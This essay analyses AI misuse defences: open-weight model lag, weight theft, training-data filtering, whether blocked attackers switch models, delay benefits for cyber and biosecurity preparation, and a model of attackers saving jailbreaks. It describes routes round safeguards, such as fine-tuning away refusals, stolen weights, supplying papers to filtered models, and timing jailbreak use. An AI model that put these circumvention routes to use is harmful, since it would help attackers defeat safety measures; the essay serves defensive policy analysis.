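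General science tests are not much help in measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because the leading models now do almost equally well on some of them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On harder science problems, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. Neither test covers the practical troubleshooting that someone trying to make a weapon would need. To measure the lag in biology, researchers could give the Virology Capabilities Test to every leading open-weight model on the day of its release and find the date when a closed model first reached the same score.

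Even without that figure, GLM-5.2 can be compared with the mid-2025 models used in the Active Site laboratory trial. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.2 is not unusually weak in biology, anyone can now download a model at least as good as those the novices used. In that case, jailbreak defences can no longer withhold the modest help that the trial may have detected. They can still withhold whatever the newest closed models add, such as better advice on the steps the 2025 models got wrong, but nobody has yet measured how much that helps in a laboratory.

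### Theft, insiders and copies

An attacker who steals a model's weights avoids every defence that runs on the developer's servers and has to overcome only the model's refusal training. A state programme would find this easier than a lone novice would.

Stolen weights give an attacker an advantage only until an equally good model is free to download. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a developer's best model. If open-weight models catch up after five months, the chance of a theft in that time is about 4%. A longer lag gives thieves more time and makes the stolen model more valuable, so a developer far ahead of open-weight models has the most reason to invest in security. The harm also depends on what the thief does next. A government would probably keep its copy secret, but if a criminal published one, anyone could use the model without waiting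 for open-weight models to catch up.

Insiders may not need to steal anything, because employees and contractors sometimes use models with fewer defences than the public version. For a time, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms its contractors used.

Anthropic has delayed its next model to improve the company's security, so it evidently does not think that security is good enough yet. But the delay does not show how hard its weights would be to steal. Outsiders can estimate how hard a model is to jailbreak by attacking a product that anyone can buy, but they need a company's permission to legally test its protection against theft.

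Some developers let customers train a closed model further on their own data. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the data are harmless, so the developer needs to test the altered model again. Rival developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such copying may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits.

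### Leaving the knowledge out of open-weight models

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to make sure the model never learns the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this in biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the training data and others on data without the documents most closely related to biological threats.

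To find those documents, the researchers made a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document. The other used a second AI system to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones, which nearly halved the share removed at that stage. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

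O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. When the models had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method quickly stopped working even when the retraining used ordinary text unrelated to biology.

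This protects an open-weight model much better than refusal training does, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the text the models had originally learned from, so a group with more text and computing power might succeed. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it does learn.

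The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it with a question. An attacker could supply published papers in the same way, or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore probably works best against novices, who may not know which papers they need or recognise them when they find them. A trained virologist could find the papers far more easily, then use the model to help apply them.

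Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of a much larger model before publishing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept this material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

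The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, so Moonshot still released a far better hacking tool than its last one. According to Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored higher than Moonshot's released model, at 85.7%. An attacker who wanted the best free model for this work could download DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, Moonshot's cuts would have been more useful.

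The Moonshot result is not a fair test of filtering from the start, because the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The base had presumably already learned from any hacking material in its original data. But the result also fits the idea that hacking ability is harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens because it depends so much on general programming skill. The cuts evidently left that skill in place, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Filtering is therefore more promising for open-weight models in biology than in computer security.

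### Whether blocked attackers switch

All these alternatives weaken jailbreak defences only if blocked attackers use them. FAR.AI expects that they will, but has not measured how many do.

The clearest example of displacement in this evidence was between Anthropic's own models. In its bird flu case, filters on the stronger Claude models left the scientist with mostly clerical help from two weaker ones. When Anthropic banned the operator who gave life scientists hidden access to Claude, the operator came back with new accounts within days rather than switching to another model. If an open-weight model had been just as useful to these customers, the operator could have offered them that instead. This is only one case, and the operator may have had other reasons to stay, such as software already built around Claude.

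Some attackers already use freely available tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers found open-source AI agents. This does not show that the attackers switched to open-source tools after a closed model refused to help them. An open-source agent can also run on a closed model, since the agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

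The importance of switching depends on how good the alternative is. Let p_A be an attacker's chance of success with a model whose defences have just become unbreakable, p_B the chance with the best alternative model, and p_0 the chance without AI. If a share d of the blocked attackers switch and the rest continue without AI, the average chance of success falls by

**(1 − d) × (p_A − p_0) + d × (p_A − p_B)**

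The table uses the earlier figures of 20% for p_A and 5% for p_0.

| Share who switch | Fall in the chance of success if p_B = 12% | Fall if p_B = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 15 points |
| 40% | 12.2 points | 9 points |
| All | 8 points | 0 points |

Once the alternative is equally good, the defence helps only against attackers who don't switch. The figures would be higher if some blocked attackers gave up. Knowing what share of blocked attackers switch therefore becomes much more important as open-weight models catch up.

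AI companies could use their own records to estimate what share of blocked projects move to other companies' models. Suppose one company tightens its filters on a known date, and the number of suspicious projects it sees each week falls from 1,000 to 400. If the other companies together would normally have seen 2,000 but now see 2,240, about 240 of the 600 missing projects, or 40%, have moved to them. The companies would have to count projects in the same way, and count only once anyone who tries several models.

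OpenAI and Google may already have the data for a first test of whether attackers switch models when they lose access to one. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, all its users lost access at once, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The two companies could check whether suspicious requests about biology or computer attacks rose in the following days and fell again when Fable 5 returned. But the model had been on sale only briefly, so few attackers may have depended on it. Changes to filters would provide more tests if companies recorded the date of each change and shared it.

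Companies could track particular attackers by comparing details of the accounts they ban, such as payment information, network addresses and samples of malicious code. They could exchange these in a coded form that reveals only the matches, so no company would have to hand over its customer list. If most banned attackers soon appeared at another company, a shared ban would be more useful than a stronger filter at any one company.

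These records would still miss attackers who moved to an open-weight model. Companies that host such models could count suspicious projects too, but nobody can monitor a model on a private machine. Investigators could fill part of that gap from the seized computers of people they arrest. The files might show which models a suspect tried, in what order, and what the suspect did after the first refusal. A few dozen such histories, published without names or technical details, would be better evidence of whether attackers switch models than any test of the models.

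## What a delay of a few months is worth

A blocked attacker who has no good alternative today may have one in a few months, when an open-weight model catches up. How much harm the wait prevents depends partly on the attacker. A five-month delay spares the people a fraudster would have defrauded in that time, and the fraudster probably cannot work twice as fast afterwards to make up for it. Someone planning a single biological attack can carry it out later, so the delay prevents harm only if they lose interest, the police find them, or better protection is in place by the time they resume.

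### A small model of delay

The following model and its numbers are invented. Suppose that unrestricted access to a dangerous ability causes one unit of harm a month until society has prepared for it, in month P, and no harm after that. Defences block a share b of the harm until month L, when an equally capable open-weight model arrives, and L is no later than P. Without defences the total harm is P. With defences it is

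**harm = (1 − b) × L + (P − L) = P − b × L**

Here (1 − b) × L is the harm done despite the defences, and P − L is the harm done between the arrival of the open-weight model and the end of the preparations.

| Case | Total harm | Fall from 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| No defences, P = 12 | 12 | none |
| Defences with b = 90%, L = 5, P = 12 | 7.5 | 38% |
| Better defences, b = 99% | 7.05 | 41% |
| Longer lag, L = 6, with b = 90% | 6.6 | 45% |
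| Faster preparation, P = 5, without defences | 5 | 58% |
| Faster preparation, P = 5, with b = 90% and L = 5 | 0.5 | 96% |

Even perfect defences would leave 7 units of harm in the second case, because they stop mattering in month 5. Improving the defences from 90% to perfect would prevent half a unit of harm, whereas one more month of lag would prevent 0.9 units and finishing the preparations a month sooner would prevent one unit. Once a developer has good defences, it may therefore do more good by helping defenders prepare, or by keeping rivals from copying its model, than by improving the defences further.

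This is not true of weak defences. If b is 20%, another month of lag saves just 0.2 units, while raising b to 90% saves 3.5. A company whose model anyone can jailbreak for $58 should strengthen its defences before trying to increase the lag.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that blocked attackers never cause the same harm later. If half of the blocked harm happens anyway once the open-weight model arrives, the defences in the second case prevent 19% of the total harm instead of 38%. If all of it does, they prevent nothing. But if society has prepared by month 5, attackers who waited find that their plans no longer work, so the delay prevents their misuse altogether.

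Harm is also unlikely to stay at one unit a month. Attackers need time to learn what a new model can do, so the early months may be the least harmful. Suppose harm grew steadily from zero to two units a month over the year. The total without defences would still be 12 units, but the defences would prevent only 16% of it, because they cover the early months, when harm is lowest.

Defences can also raise P, because filters that block defenders slow their preparations. In the second case the defences save 4.5 units, so they would do more harm than good if they delayed preparation by more than 4.5 months. This is a strong reason to give vetted defenders early access.

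Preparation is also gradual, and models gain new abilities while defenders are still preparing for earlier ones. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model comes next, but some work has to start again when a model can find flaws that earlier ones missed.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the clearest attempt to use a delay to prepare. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos models so they can find and fix flaws in important software. They had roughly four to seven months, judging by AISI's lag for cyberattacks, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare.

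Some partners used the access quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Techzine. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In its first report on the project, Anthropic said a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. By October, Glasswing had helped find more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

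Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have gone more slowly. Anthropic searches this software for flaws, reports them to the maintainers (the people who run each project, often as volunteers) and keeps a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had yet to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic's models had produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

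Anthropic (2026) gives a higher total on its dashboard, with 629 repairs among 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects by 2 November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that the ledger omits whatever partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. The ledger therefore understates what Glasswing has achieved, but outsiders can check only what it lists.

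Even on Anthropic's count, reports are arriving much faster than repairs. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to a copy of its text at Openwall (2026). Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100 a month. Many of the reports are recent, so more repairs will follow, and some reports need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe a security flaw, as Poireault also reports.

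There are now more flaws than people who can check and repair them. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its reporting, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk from cyberattacks enough. AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Stronger models have appeared since, and one might do considerably better.

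Many defenders also got access late. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that vetted security teams could apply for three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1. By then, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for about two months, and it can build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview can.

### Record numbers of flaws and repairs

The increase extends far beyond Glasswing. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches that use AI, but only about 0.5% of the year's entries to Anthropic.

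Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports. Its previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020. It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to over 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month.

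These totals measure effort better than safety, because attackers use very few of the flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says that it has stayed steady. If the share stays steady while the number of flaws doubles, the number of attacked flaws doubles too. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a story for the news site The Record, gives a narrower count. It reports that Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. This rise does not show that the effort failed, because nobody knows how much larger it would have been without the repairs.

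Publishing a repair can even help attackers for a while. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google's researchers think that attackers may be using AI to do this faster. In one case, an AI agent had found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Within four days of its disclosure a group was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were too. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to research by the ratings company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Large companies often test each update before installing it, in case it breaks other software, and more than a thousand updates in a month make that much harder. In the delay model, society has prepared only when users have installed the repairs, so P can come months after the software company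 publishes them.

### Preparation in biology takes years

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA. Screening these orders protects against attackers whichever AI model they used, if any. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, much as a user blocked by one model needs only another that is easy to jailbreak. An attacker might also split an order among several suppliers, or buy a machine that makes DNA on a laboratory bench.

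A delay of five months is short compared with how long rules to close these gaps have taken. The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or replacement framework.

Detection and treatment are slow for other reasons. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in waste water or in samples from patients. To catch an outbreak early, they need enough sites, frequent samples and staff who can tell which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous. Vaccine makers worked exceptionally fast against COVID-19, but it still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's sequence for the first widely tested vaccine to receive emergency approval. It then took most of another year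 for half the world's population to get a first dose. Governments can buy masks and respirators in advance, but factories need time to make them and stockpiles expire.

If preparation takes five years in the delay model (P = 60) and the lag is five months, defences that block 90% of misuse prevent only 7.5% of the total harm. Blocking 99% prevents just over 8%. Blocking 90% with a two-year lag prevents 36%. If the lag stays at five months and defences block 90%, preparing in two years instead of five cuts total harm by about 65%, from 55.5 units to 19.5. These figures are only illustrative, especially as nobody has measured the lag in biology well. But they suggest that biology needs a much longer lag than computer security does. Filtering the training data of open-weight models is one of the few ways to lengthen the lag.

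The defences are worth having despite the slow timetable. A catastrophe that kills a million people is worth delaying even by a few months, and a 7.5% reduction in that risk would justify a good deal of expense. But because the timetable is slow, governments have to start preparing before a dangerous model appears.

### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

Attackers can also benefit from waiting. A jailbreak that works today may still work on next year's stronger model, where it would be more valuable, and using it now could reveal it to the developer. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it.

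Suppose an attacker waits Δ months before using a jailbreak. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the developer improves its filters, someone else reports the same method, or the method fails on newer models. The models' abilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked. Relative to using it today, the expected value of waiting is

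**U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)**

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

**Δ\* = h / ln 2 − τ**

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. With that value, the attacker benefits from waiting only if the half-life h is longer than about three months.

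| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | Almost 7 years | 7.8 times |

The last row uses an estimate, cited in the essay, that secret software flaws have a median survival of about five years. Jailbreaks probably do not last nearly that long on the best-defended models, because developers keep retraining their filters.

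Fast patching weakens the incentive to wait by shortening h. If other people often find the same jailbreaks, and the developer fixes each one within days of a report, a saved jailbreak may be useless by the time the stronger model arrives. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks help for the same reason. If a developer leaves well-known jailbreaks working for a year, attackers have no such reason to use theirs right away.

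Repairing only the jailbreaks that attackers have already used could encourage attackers to save new ones. An attacker who expects to lose a method within a day of using it has good reason to keep it for the most valuable occasion. To discourage saving, a developer has to find weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, through its own testing and outside reports. The essay's model does not separate these two effects, because it assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak once, now or later.

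The result also assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount of value. If the value doubled every τ months instead, an attacker would gain by waiting indefinitely whenever h was longer than τ. If the value levelled off, as it might for someone who needs only one working procedure, there would be less reason to wait. The result also assumes a patient and calculating attacker. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving jailbreaks, but it offers no direct evidence of this. An open-weight model further weakens the incentive to save jailbreaks, since nobody needs one for an ability they can download.

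If such groups exist, tests on current models overstate how well the defences will hold when a much stronger model comes out. In the delay model, if saved jailbreaks cut b to 50% for the first two months after launch, before the developer restores it to 90%, total harm rises from 7.5 to 8.3 units. A developer could reduce this risk by first releasing the model only to vetted users, because a saved jailbreak is useless to someone without an account.

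### How to tell whether defenders are using the time well

Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of repaired flaws is a poor guide, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A better test would measure what an attacker can still do. On the day a company launches a dangerous model, testers could run it against copies of 100 typical networks, set up with the software that hospitals, water companies and small businesses have installed. When an open-weight equivalent arrives, they would update the copies to match what those organisations have installed by then and repeat the test with the original model. Using the same model both times would ensure that any difference in the results came from changes to the networks.

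If the model broke into 40 networks the first time and 35 the second, defenders would have wasted most of the delay. If it broke into only five the second time, the delay would have prevented a lot of harm. The testers should also record how long each organisation takes to install an urgent repair, because three months is far too long when attackers need four days, however many flaws the software companies fix.

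In biology, inspectors could send every known DNA supplier disguised orders for harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences, and publish the share that passed screening. Health agencies could run exercises to measure how many days a laboratory takes to notice a new pathogen, and how many more a factory needs to deliver the first vaccine doses. Repeating these tests every year would show whether protection was improving faster than the models.

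Governments could also publish an estimate of how many months of preparation remain for each dangerous ability, next to an estimate of when open-weight models will have it. If experts expect to need 12 more months in April and still expect to need 12 more in September, preparation has made no progress during five months of the delay that the defences provided. For computer attacks, a reasonable target is to finish the most important repairs before open-weight models have the ability. In biology, no government could finish the most important preparations within a lag of a few months, so governments would have to start well before any model had the ability.
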